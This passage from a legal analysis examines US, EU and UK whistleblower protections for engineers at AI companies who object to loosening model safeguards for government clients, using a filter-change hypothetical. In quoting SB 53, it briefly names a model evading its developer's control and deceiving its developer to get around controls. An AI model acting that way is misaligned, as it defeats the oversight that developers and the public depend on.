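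Staff should be able to object to lawful uses, but no employee should be able to veto them. In variant B, the engineer should be able to tell management that its contract contradicts its published policy. Management could then keep the contract, provided it stopped telling the public something untrue. In variant C, the engineer should be able to give evidence about the merged records to someone who can pass it to the agency, which would then decide whether to keep using the model.

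Personal refusal falls between voice and veto. If the engineer in variant C still won't raise the cut-off, the company can usually ask a colleague to do it, and the client loses perhaps a day. The democratic argument gives the company no strong reason to fire the engineer in that case. But when only a few people can do a job, as at Apple in 2016, their refusals could together amount to a veto. A company that allows such refusals should therefore find out who is willing to do the work before promising it to a client.

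## Which concerns a worker may lawfully report

US law protects only some of what staff might say about lawful uses of AI. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law doesn't forbid, so a company can usually fire an engineer for telling a manager that a project is dangerous or dishonest, unless a statute covers the report.

Apart from the special rules for government contractors, the main statutes cover reports of a breach of the law, a danger to the public or a false statement by the company. They also limit who can make a protected report, and none lists journalists as permitted recipients.

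### Breaches of the law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what they have "reasonable cause to believe" is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The law protects a mistaken report if the employee had reasonable grounds for it. The report can go to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

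One case tested this law in a situation in which a government client gave the questionable instruction. Aaron Killgore worked for SpecPro, a firm that was writing an environmental assessment for the US Army Reserve, which wanted to land helicopters at a site in Texas. He learned that the Army had been flying training missions there for more than a decade. The Army's project leader told the team to leave this out and not to keep a written record of it. Killgore told her that the omission would violate federal environmental law. He says he also discussed its legality with his supervisor, who told him to "do what the client asked". SpecPro fired him in June 2017, on the day the project leader complained about him to its managers.

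A trial judge ruled for SpecPro, but the federal appeals court for the western states revived Killgore's claim that SpecPro had punished him for his reports. In *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC*, Judge Sanchez (2022) held that section 1102.5 protected what Killgore told his supervisor. It also protected what he told the project leader, even though she had given the instruction, because she worked for a government agency. The protection applied even though raising such problems was part of his job and nobody had yet signed the assessment. The court left a jury to decide whether his belief was reasonable and whether his reports contributed to his dismissal.

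On this reasoning, an engineer who thinks loosening a filter would be illegal can report it before making the change, to the client as well as the company. The environmental law in Killgore's case governs federal agencies, which suggests that an employee can report a client's violation as well as the employer's. But Killgore's report did not stop the client. SpecPro submitted the assessment that September, and the chapters describing the Army's plan did not mention the earlier flights.

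In California, a report can qualify for protection even if the recipient already knows about the violation. Justice Liu (2023) wrote this for a unanimous state Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, which involved a nightclub bartender whose boss fired her after she complained to him about unpaid wages. The ruling rejects an argument an employer might make against an engineer who complains to the manager behind an instruction, that the engineer has disclosed nothing new.

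Section 1102.5 has important gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. The section also lets employers discipline staff who disclose trade secrets, so an engineer would be safer describing a change to a filter than handing over the filter's code. And it protects only reports of illegality. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a warning from the governor's expert working group that a company may create a clear risk without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy.

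### Fraud at listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It covers companies that have registered their shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, along with many of their subsidiaries and contractors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies, so the Act protects their staff.

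The act protects an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee can report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

Judge Lynch, in *Baker v Smith Wesson* (2022), interpreted Sarbanes-Oxley as protecting only reports of the kinds of violation it lists. The act does not cover reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", though business groups opposing parts of SB 53 told California's legislators that it did. An engineer at a publicly traded company who warns that a model will get people killed therefore has no claim under the act unless the warning also concerns fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

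### Danger under New York law

New York protects workers who report dangers more broadly than California does. Under section 740 of its Labor Law, an employee may report an employer's "activity, policy or practice" that they reasonably believe violates the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* shows that the section also covers former employees and individual contractors. Before an amendment took effect in 2022, a worker had to show an actual violation of the law that also endangered the public, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*.

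The worker can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes courts, agencies, police forces, and members of Congress and their staff. Before going to a public body, the worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception could often help an engineer whose manager gave the instruction to relax safeguards.

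The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, included a separate protection for AI workers. According to the National Law Review's summary, it prohibited retaliation for reports about activities that may pose an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act, signed on 27 March 2026, removed the whole section containing this protection. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* also notes that the final version has no whistleblower protections.

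Section 740 limits the loss, because it already protects reports of danger and doesn't require anything like the 100 deaths or serious injuries that the original act used to define critical harm. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, section 740 will also protect workers in New York who report a developer for breaking that act, for example by failing to publish a safety framework.

### Catastrophic risks under SB 53

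California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, created a protection specifically for AI workers. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The act lets "covered employees" report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken the law, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

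That term has a narrow definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the act. There must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a model will make a material contribution to a disaster. The disaster must either kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

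- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded three sources of risk from the definition: information that people could already find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model, harm that involves other software and to which the model did not materially contribute, and "lawful activity of the federal government".

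It isn't always clear which companies the act covers. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Yet Anthropic had told legislators a few months earlier that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power a company has used, so LawAI's list was probably incomplete. Once a company qualifies, its staff can report dangers from its smaller models too, because the whistleblower provisions refer to foundation models of any size. That could matter for a custom model the company builds for a government client.

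### Lawful federal activity

The exclusion of lawful federal activity is the most important limit for staff working on US government contracts. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the law is the main limit on what an agency may do with a model, and SB 53 does not protect warnings about the dangers of lawful federal use. Suppose an employee has good evidence that a model controlling weapons without human supervision will mistake civilians for soldiers and kill hundreds of them in one attack. The act does not treat this as a catastrophic risk if the government's use of the weapon is lawful, and if the use is unlawful, section 1102.5 already protects a report of the violation.

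Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful federal activity can be extremely dangerous. Luskin's example is atomic bomb testing in Nevada, which was lawful but killed people and left others with lasting health problems.

The committee's analysis lists the exclusion among changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One reasonable argument for it is that a state has limited authority over federal operations, and California's attorney general is not an obvious person to assess the safety of a military operation. But the exclusion is broader than this argument requires, because it also removes SB 53's protection from an employee who takes the same warning to a federal authority or their own manager, and neither report would involve the state in judging federal policy.

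The danger provision may still help in some disputes over government work. The exclusion doesn't mention foreign governments or state and local police, so an employee could report a catastrophic risk from a model's use by any of them. If a model might escape its user's control during a lawful federal project, the employee could argue that the risk comes from the model's behaviour and not from the government's activity. The company could argue the reverse, since the wording supports either reading.

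SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract that requires a looser filter probably doesn't conflict with an employee's right to report it, because the company can loosen the filter without punishing the employee. A clause forbidding staff to discuss the work with state officials might conflict. If it does, the government and the company could reduce the employee's protection through a contract the employee had no part in negotiating.

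### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes injury or property loss. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

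Luskin thinks this definition leaves out too many people who might notice a problem, including consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address such incidents. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this left outside testers and auditors without protection.

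LawAI's assessment is more mixed. It thinks the definition could include a large share of a developer's staff, since anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing unauthorized access to the weights. But it accepts that a court might limit the definition to the safety team, or even to the members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

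The broad reading fits the words of the act quite well, because a security engineer addresses the risk of a model being stolen. But a court could conclude that the legislature must have meant to exclude some employees, because it wrote "covered employee" instead of "employee". Engineers have to decide whether to speak up before a court settles the question, so the uncertainty may deter them even if the definition turns out to be broad.

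The two assessments differ less about the threshold for harm. Luskin calls 50 deaths or $1 billion too high and predicts that companies will use the many qualifications to dispute claims in court. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. Luskin overstates the burden on whistleblowers by suggesting that they would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. They need only have reasonable cause to believe that it is, a standard LawAI considers favourable to them, although the definition of the risk is still very demanding.

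The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the opposite complaint. They argued that a test based on danger is too subjective, especially in research, where people disagree about what is risky, and that employees and companies need a clear test, such as whether the conduct is illegal. Illegality is easier to define, but New York applies very similar wording to every industry without requiring a catastrophe, so the difficulty of defining danger doesn't explain why California set its threshold so high.

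Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, because such a violation breaks state law and so falls under section 1102.5. The act expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees. LawAI considers the wider range of reportable violations the act's major success, and this is the part of the act most likely to help an employee who discovers that a company has misled the public.

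### Broken public promises

A company that breaks a public promise doesn't necessarily break the law. To be protected, an employee usually has to report a breach of a law that makes the false statement illegal.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its most powerful models or about how it manages them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about whether they follow it. The ban on false statements does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

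Suppose a large developer's framework promises a filter against biological weapons on every version of its model, and a manager removes the filter for a federal defence laboratory. An engineer could report that the company isn't following its framework, without having to estimate how many people might die. The company might reply that the laboratory's work is lawful federal activity and so falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. That reply would weaken a claim that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risk, but it is less convincing against a claim that the company had ignored its own published rules.

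The company could avoid the violation by changing the framework before removing the filter, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could also redact details to protect national security, though it would generally have to describe the kind of information removed and explain why. SB 53 therefore makes such a safeguard harder to weaken secretly but doesn't require the company to keep it.

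Securities law offers a second way to report a broken promise, and it isn't limited to catastrophic risk. An employee can argue that the company deceived investors by telling them it would not sell its AI for a certain use, then selling it for that use without correcting the statement. Investors who care about the company's reputation or legal exposure would then have bought shares on false information. Because the employee is reporting the deception, the use itself can be lawful. The former Google employee who complained to the SEC about the company's work with an Israeli military contractor made this argument.

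The statement must have been important to a reasonable investor, which is hard to show when the contract is small compared with the company's revenue. Companies also tend to leave room for exceptions in their policies. Anthropic's usage policy openly allows for government exceptions, so an investor who read it could hardly claim that the company had promised none.

Sarbanes-Oxley covers these reports at listed companies. Unlisted companies also commit securities fraud if they lie to the people who buy their shares. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of any federal statute, so a California employee of an unlisted developer could make much the same report.

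### The filter example under each law

Suppose the engineer in the filter example reports the manager's instruction to a recipient that the relevant law allows. The likely results are:

| Law | A: illegal profiling | B: lawful profiling that contradicts company policy | C: lawful profiling that the engineer thinks dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected, with reasonable grounds | Only if the false policy breaks another law | Not protected |
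| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Not protected without fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Possibly, if the company misled investors | Not protected |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Protected, with reasonable grounds | Probably not protected, unless the false policy breaks a law | Possibly protected |
| SB 53, danger to the public | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53, false statements | Not protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |

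In variant A, the manager's instruction alone gives the engineer no reasonable grounds to suspect illegal interception. The engineer would need more evidence, such as files full of American addresses and a message in which someone admits that the agency had no court order. In New York, the engineer would also have to identify an activity of the employer, such as the company's decision to process the intercepted messages. If this evidence is classified, separate rules determine who may receive it.

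SB 53's danger provision doesn't help the engineer. The exclusion for lawful federal activity no longer applies, because the agency is breaking the law, but compiling files on people is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. The engineer also might not be a covered employee, because a filter against profiling has little to do with critical safety incidents, though LawAI's broad reading could include an engineer who also maintains the filters against weapons or cyberattacks.

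In Variant B, the engineer can prove without secret information that the company's website is wrong. But SB 53's rule against false statements doesn't apply, because the company's ban on tracking people without their consent isn't a statement about catastrophic risk. The engineer could try another part of the act, which requires developers to publish the "generally applicable restrictions" on a model's use when they release it. If the company listed the tracking ban among those restrictions after promising the agency an exception, the engineer might call the list inaccurate. The company would answer that a rule with one exception still applies generally, and it would probably win.

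The engineer's claim that the company misled investors is much stronger if the company repeated its promise in an SEC filing or a share offering than if the promise appeared only on a page for customers. The engineer should therefore look for the promise in the company's financial documents before deciding what to report.

In variant C, the engineer's evidence concerns people in other countries whose records the model has merged. In California, section 1102.5 doesn't apply because nobody has broken the law. SB 53 doesn't apply because the client is a federal agency acting lawfully, officials decide what to do with the files, and the mistakes would probably harm people one at a time.

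In New York, the engineer could argue that supplying an unreliable model creates a substantial and specific danger. Examples of merged records would help show that the danger is specific. The company could reply that the agency's analysts check every match, or that "the public" in a state labour law doesn't include foreigners abroad. Section 740 doesn't define "the public", so the engineer might lose. But an engineer in the company's New York office would have a claim, while a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence would have none under these statutes.

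## Reporting on military, intelligence and secret work

Federal law protects employees of government contractors who report a serious danger, even when nobody has broken the law. California's general whistleblower law does not, so a San Francisco engineer with no state claim may still have a federal one if the client is the US government. The strength of the federal claim depends on the agency, the type of agreement it signed and whether the report contains secrets.

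### Contractors to the Pentagon and civilian agencies

The main law for defence contractors is 10 U.S.C. § 4701. It forbids a contractor or subcontractor to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for certain reports. The Department of Defense's *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, the procurement rules that implement the law, cover information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of:

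- gross mismanagement of a department contract
- a gross waste of department funds
- an abuse of authority relating to a department contract
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a department contract
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The law protects reports of a danger even if it involves no breach of the contract or of any law, but it protects reports of a violation only if the violation relates to a department contract. An appeals court rejected a claim by a contractor's employee in Baghdad who had reported an incident at a bar and lost her job after refusing a transfer. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, the court held that she had not alleged a protected disclosure. An engineer who reports illegality should therefore explain how it relates to the contract.

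The employee also has to report to the right recipient. In government, that means a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress), law enforcement, a court or grand jury, or a department employee responsible for overseeing or managing contracts. Inside the company, the recipient must have "the responsibility to investigate, discover, or address misconduct". A compliance office clearly qualifies, but a manager who only assigns work may not, so an engineer who objects only to the manager who ordered the change may not be protected.

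Engineers who raise concerns with the military officers they work beside may not be protected, because an officer who uses a model does not necessarily manage the contract for it. *DoD IG Narrowing Whistleblower Protections*, by the watchdog group POGO, criticizes a ruling in which the Pentagon's inspector general denied protection to John Edwards, a contractor's employee, because he had told the wrong defence officials. POGO argued that many more officials manage contracts than the inspector general recognized.

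An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the department's inspector general. The complaint must identify the contractor, the contract, the disclosure and its recipient, and the reprisal. It must also state the violation of law that led to the disclosure, which is awkward for someone who warned about a lawful danger. The law separately protects disclosures about dangers, so that employee should say plainly that the disclosure concerned one.

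The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and report, and the employee can agree to up to 180 more. The head of the agency then has 30 days to reject the claim or order a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay. In a dispute over a safeguard, the client's own leadership therefore decides whether the contractor mistreated the employee who objected. But if the agency head refuses relief, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the contractor in federal court, where a judge or jury considers the claim afresh.

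The burden of proof favours the employee, who need only show that the report contributed to the reprisal, for instance because a manager knew of the report and acted soon afterwards. The contractor must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The law also forbids a contractor from retaliating against an employee at a government official's request, unless the official had the authority to give a binding order and gave one. If an officer only suggests that an engineer should leave the project, the company can't defend the reprisal by saying that it was trying to please its customer.

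A nearly identical law, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, covers contractors to civilian agencies. Congress created it in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in 2016. Employees can't sign away their rights under either law, and section 4712 requires agencies to ensure that contractors inform their staff of those rights in writing.

The early results were poor for employees. A GAO review of the pilot, summarized in the National Law Review, found that inspectors general had investigated only 44 of 127 reprisal complaints. None of the investigations completed by then had substantiated a reprisal. Some complaints were no doubt weak, but these results give an employee little reason to expect to win before the case reaches court.

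### Agreements that may not count as contracts

The Pentagon buys some of its AI through "other transaction agreements", including the $200 million award to OpenAI for a prototype that it announced in June 2025. The Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions* defines these agreements as legally binding instruments other than standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. They let the department do business with technology companies that would not accept its usual purchasing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that the department's use of them grew from 496 actions in the 2017 financial year to 4,391 in 2022.

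The exemption from purchasing rules may also remove protections for staff. *The Federal Government's "Other Transaction" Authority* (Vadiee and Garland, 2018) explains that other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. According to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), statutes that apply only to procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements do not apply to them. The department's earlier *OT Guide* (2002) advised officials that they "may also want to consider" adding whistleblower protections to an agreement. The department evidently thought that employees might otherwise have none.

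There is a reasonable argument that the whistleblower rules cover other transactions. According to the 2023 guide, an other transaction has every legal element of a contract, and either party can enforce it. The rules refer to a "DoD contract", without the word "procurement". *"Other Transactions" Are Government Contracts* (2019), a law journal article, argues in its title for classifying them as contracts. However, Congress placed section 4701 in the part of the U.S. Code on acquisition, which helps a company argue that it is a procurement law.

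The employee seems to have the better argument, since the statute is meant to protect people who report misuse of public money or danger to the public, and both can arise under any kind of agreement. But an engineer would have to risk their job to find out whether that argument holds. The department could remove the doubt by following its own 2002 advice and writing the protection into each AI agreement.

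### Intelligence contractors

Neither law covers a report by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or if the employee discovered the problem while working for that agency. Many AI companies supply both ordinary military units and intelligence agencies. An engineer at such a company who reports a concern about how a military command uses a model to analyse NSA intercepts could therefore lose the protection of section 4701, even though the command is not an intelligence agency.

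A separate law, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, covers employees of contractors to the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and several other intelligence agencies. Congress added this coverage in January 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* gives the current text.

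In some respects this law protects more than its defence counterpart. An employee may report a violation of any federal law, whether or not it relates to a contract, and may report mismanagement that isn't "gross". The law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers. The employee may report to a supervisor in the direct chain of command, even one who took part in the mismanagement or created the danger. Until 2022 the law did not protect intelligence contractors' staff who raised concerns with their own employers.

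Outside the company, the employee has fewer options: the Director of National Intelligence, a responsible supervisor at the agency, the relevant inspectors general, and the congressional intelligence committees and their members. The list omits the GAO, the Justice Department and members of Congress who don't sit on those committees.

The main weakness of Section 3234 is enforcement, which it leaves to the President. The President must follow the procedures for other federal employees as far as possible. The section doesn't give the employee a right to sue the contractor before a jury, so an engineer who objects to something the White House wants would have to rely on a process it controls.

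Some contractors' staff may be protected by neither section 4701 nor section 3234. Section 4701 excludes every part of the intelligence community, including the intelligence branches of the armed services and part of the FBI. Section 3234 covers six named agencies and any others the President adds, but excludes the FBI. An engineer working for an army intelligence unit would seem to have no protection under either section unless a President had added that unit.

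The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a formal way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. They take the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about public policy. A complaint that the government should not use AI for targeting would probably fail, but one with evidence that a particular system misidentifies people might succeed.

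### Secret information and the press

None of these lists includes journalists, so a contractor's employee who goes to the press has no protection under these laws, even if the information isn't secret. Some federal employees are better off because the law that protects them has no closed list of recipients. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from certain flights. The information was sensitive but not classified. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the law protected him because only a regulation, not a statute, prohibited the disclosure.

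Disclosing classified information to the press can be a crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it an offence for someone who has information about national defence to wilfully pass it to a person not entitled to receive it. If the information isn't in a document or other physical form, the person must have reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offence. A different provision covers classified information about communications intelligence, which an NSA contractor's work might well involve.

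Guilt under the law depends on what people knew and did, and wanting to inform the public is not a defence. Samuel Morison, a navy intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defence magazine in 1984. He argued that Congress had meant to punish spies, not people who talk to the press, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988.

Section 4712 creates no right to disclose classified information, and the Pentagon's rules for section 4701 contain the same limit. The recipient of a secret report must therefore be listed in the whistleblower law and have both the clearance and the need to see the material. A compliance officer without a clearance meets only the first requirement, and the same might be true of a judge's clerk or a congressman's assistant.

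An inspector general with cleared staff is usually the safest choice, but classified complaints still have to be submitted the right way. A 2016 archived copy of the DoD Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Complaints* page warned that the website could accept only unclassified complaints and directed people with classified ones to separate instructions. An engineer who entered classified details in the ordinary form would have mishandled them, even if they were trying to report lawfully.

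Engineers can sometimes report a problem without revealing classified information. The fact that a model confuses people with the same name may be unclassified if the engineer saw it happen in the company's own tests, but the name of the agency, the list of targets or the location of an operation may be classified. The engineer can tell the inspector general that more evidence exists and let cleared investigators collect it.

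### Non-disclosure agreements that omit the right to report

People given access to secret work sign non-disclosure agreements. Congress requires the government's agreements to state that they do not override the right to report wrongdoing, and forbids agencies to spend money enforcing any that lack this statement. On 18 August 2026, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* found that the agency had not complied.

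The NSA could not produce a list of its non-disclosure agreements. The inspectors searched the agency's files and found five that the NSA had written itself. One mentioned whistleblower protections but lacked the current wording, and the other four did not mention them. Five other documents implied a duty of secrecy but were not labelled non-disclosure agreements. They also lacked the current wording, as did the template for the electronic notices that people acknowledge when they gain access to especially restricted programmes.

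Two standard government forms that new NSA employees sign did contain the right wording. The NSA also gives its employees annual training on whistleblowing, so most had probably heard of their rights. The agency accepted all three of the inspectors' recommendations, including one to correct the existing agreements.

The inspectors left out agreements written only for people who are not government employees, and the law lets agencies adapt the wording for such people when they do intelligence work. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether a contractor's agreement is any better, though the inspectors warned that the findings might also affect the NSA's wider group of affiliates. An engineer at an AI company who has just promised lifelong secrecy may not know that a missing paragraph doesn't cancel anyone's right to report.

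The Trump administration has introduced a government-wide non-disclosure form for federal employees. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions*, reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, reduced it from a contract to a certification before finalizing it in December. Lawyers still expect it to discourage whistleblowers. Because the form is for government employees, it would affect AI engineers indirectly. An official who has seen how an agency uses a model might become less willing to confirm an engineer's suspicion.

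### What an engineer can know

Even an engineer who knows the law may not know what the client is doing. During the US war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon's Maven targeting system reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

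Amodei had strong reason to find out, and far more access to officials than an ordinary engineer. His answer is consistent with Anthropic's statement to the courts that it has no view of its models on classified networks. An engineer who improved how Claude reads satellite images might later see news of the strike and never learn whether an analyst used Claude on that target.

The usual legal test helps the employee a little, because it does not require proof of what happened on the secret network. The test is whether a sensible outsider who knew what the employee knew, or could easily have found out, could reach the same conclusion. But a news report that a strike went wrong, plus the knowledge that the Pentagon uses Claude, gives little reason to believe that Claude caused the error, and even less to believe that anyone broke the law.

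Engineers know much more about their own part of the work than about particular operations. They can see the instruction to change a filter, the results of tests before and after the change, and any complaints from the client. They may also know that a manager ignored a warning. A report based on such evidence is stronger than a guess about a particular operation, and the engineer can make it before anyone is hurt. An inspector general can then compare the report with the agency's records, which the engineer will never see.

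An engineer can also report the gap in knowledge itself. If a company removes monitoring and nobody at the agency takes it over, the model may fail without anyone noticing. Whether this is a "substantial and specific" danger depends on what the model does. The argument is much stronger for a system that recommends targets than for one that summarizes personnel files.

### The filter example under federal law

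If the intelligence agency in the filter example is the NSA, section 3234 applies to the engineer.

In variant A, an engineer with evidence of the illegal interception can report a violation of federal law. Telling the manager is protected as long as the manager is allowed to see the evidence. The NSA's inspector general is a better choice, because that office can handle the secret material and examine the agency as well as the company. An engineer who has the manager's instruction but no such evidence could ask the company's lawyers whether the client has legal authority.

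Variant B is harder because the company's breach of its own policy does not in itself violate federal law. The engineer's best argument is that the false policy deceives customers, which the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids. But the Federal Trade Commission, which is best placed to judge that claim, is not on the intelligence law's list of recipients. If the company has misled investors, securities law may be more useful.

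Federal law helps the engineer most in variant C. Section 3234 protects a warning about the merged records even though the work is lawful, so the engineer in San Francisco now has a claim. The company could still argue, as it could in New York, that foreigners abroad are not "the public". The engineer can reduce that risk by also reporting mismanagement, since an agency that relies on files it has reason to distrust is arguably mismanaging its work.

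The engineer would have a stronger remedy if the client were an ordinary military command or a civilian agency, because the case could reach a jury. But the engineer would have to report to someone responsible for dealing with misconduct, not just to the manager who gave the order. Since an engineer may not know which agency is the client, a sensible start is a written report to the company's compliance office, which is likely to meet the conditions of all three laws. The report should leave out anything secret.

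### A proposed system for reporting AI incidents

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a reporting system for military AI for inclusion in the 2027 defence bill. According to Wiley's alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the Pentagon would collect and analyse reports from its own personnel and from contractors and subcontractors at every level. It would also have to set up a process for protected disclosures that could handle classified information.

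An "incident" would include unintended harm from an AI system, even if the harm is only foreseeable and has not yet happened. A system that goes beyond its "approved guardrails" would also count, as would a material drop in its performance. The merged records in variant C would fit the language on foreseeable harm. The language on guardrails would help less, because a filter the client has agreed to loosen is still operating within approved limits. The reporting system could therefore record accidents but not the decisions that made them more likely.

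Wiley's lawyers also noted that the draft offered little protection. Someone who reported in good faith would not face "adverse contract action" on the basis of that report alone. That might reassure a company that fears losing business, but it doesn't clearly stop the company from firing the employee who made the report. The employee would still need to rely on section 4701 for protection against being fired.

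The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. Its announcement did not mention the AI reporting system. Congress still had to vote on that text, so contractors' staff could not yet rely on the proposal.

A separate Senate bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The sponsors, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, presented the bill as a way to manage security risks, including threats from insiders. But it could also help whistleblowers, because an employee who knew that the company had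 concealed a reportable failure could report a breach of the rules.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more kinds of people than the American laws do. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, data protection and public procurement. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority.

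The directive also allows a worker to go public, including to the press, if an authority has received a report and failed to act in time, or if the worker has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. No American contractor law discussed here has an equivalent rule.

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself. An engineer at an AI company can now report, for example, that a developer has ignored its duties to assess and reduce the risks of its most powerful models.

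Both laws largely exclude defence work. The directive leaves national security to the member states, does not override their rules on classified information, and generally excludes reports about defence procurement. The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company supplies them, so engineers working on those systems have no breach of the act to report.

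The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A system that a company sells to both an army and a police force remains under the act, since policing is not automatically national security. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while some of the act's duties concern the general-purpose models those systems are built on. An engineer could reasonably argue that a company must meet those duties for a model it sells commercially, regardless of how an army uses a copy.

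In the filter example, a European intelligence agency that ordered a custom profiling system would almost certainly fall outside the AI Act. Data protection law might offer slightly more protection. In its 2020 *Privacy International* judgment, the EU's highest court held that EU law applies when a state makes telecoms companies hand over data to intelligence agencies, although it doesn't cover the agencies' own activities. An engineer could argue that the same reasoning applies to an AI company that processes data for an agency. A national law that explicitly covers such work would protect the engineer much better, and member states are free to pass one.

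### The United Kingdom

UK law matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to employment law. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several failings, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The failing can occur in Britain or abroad.

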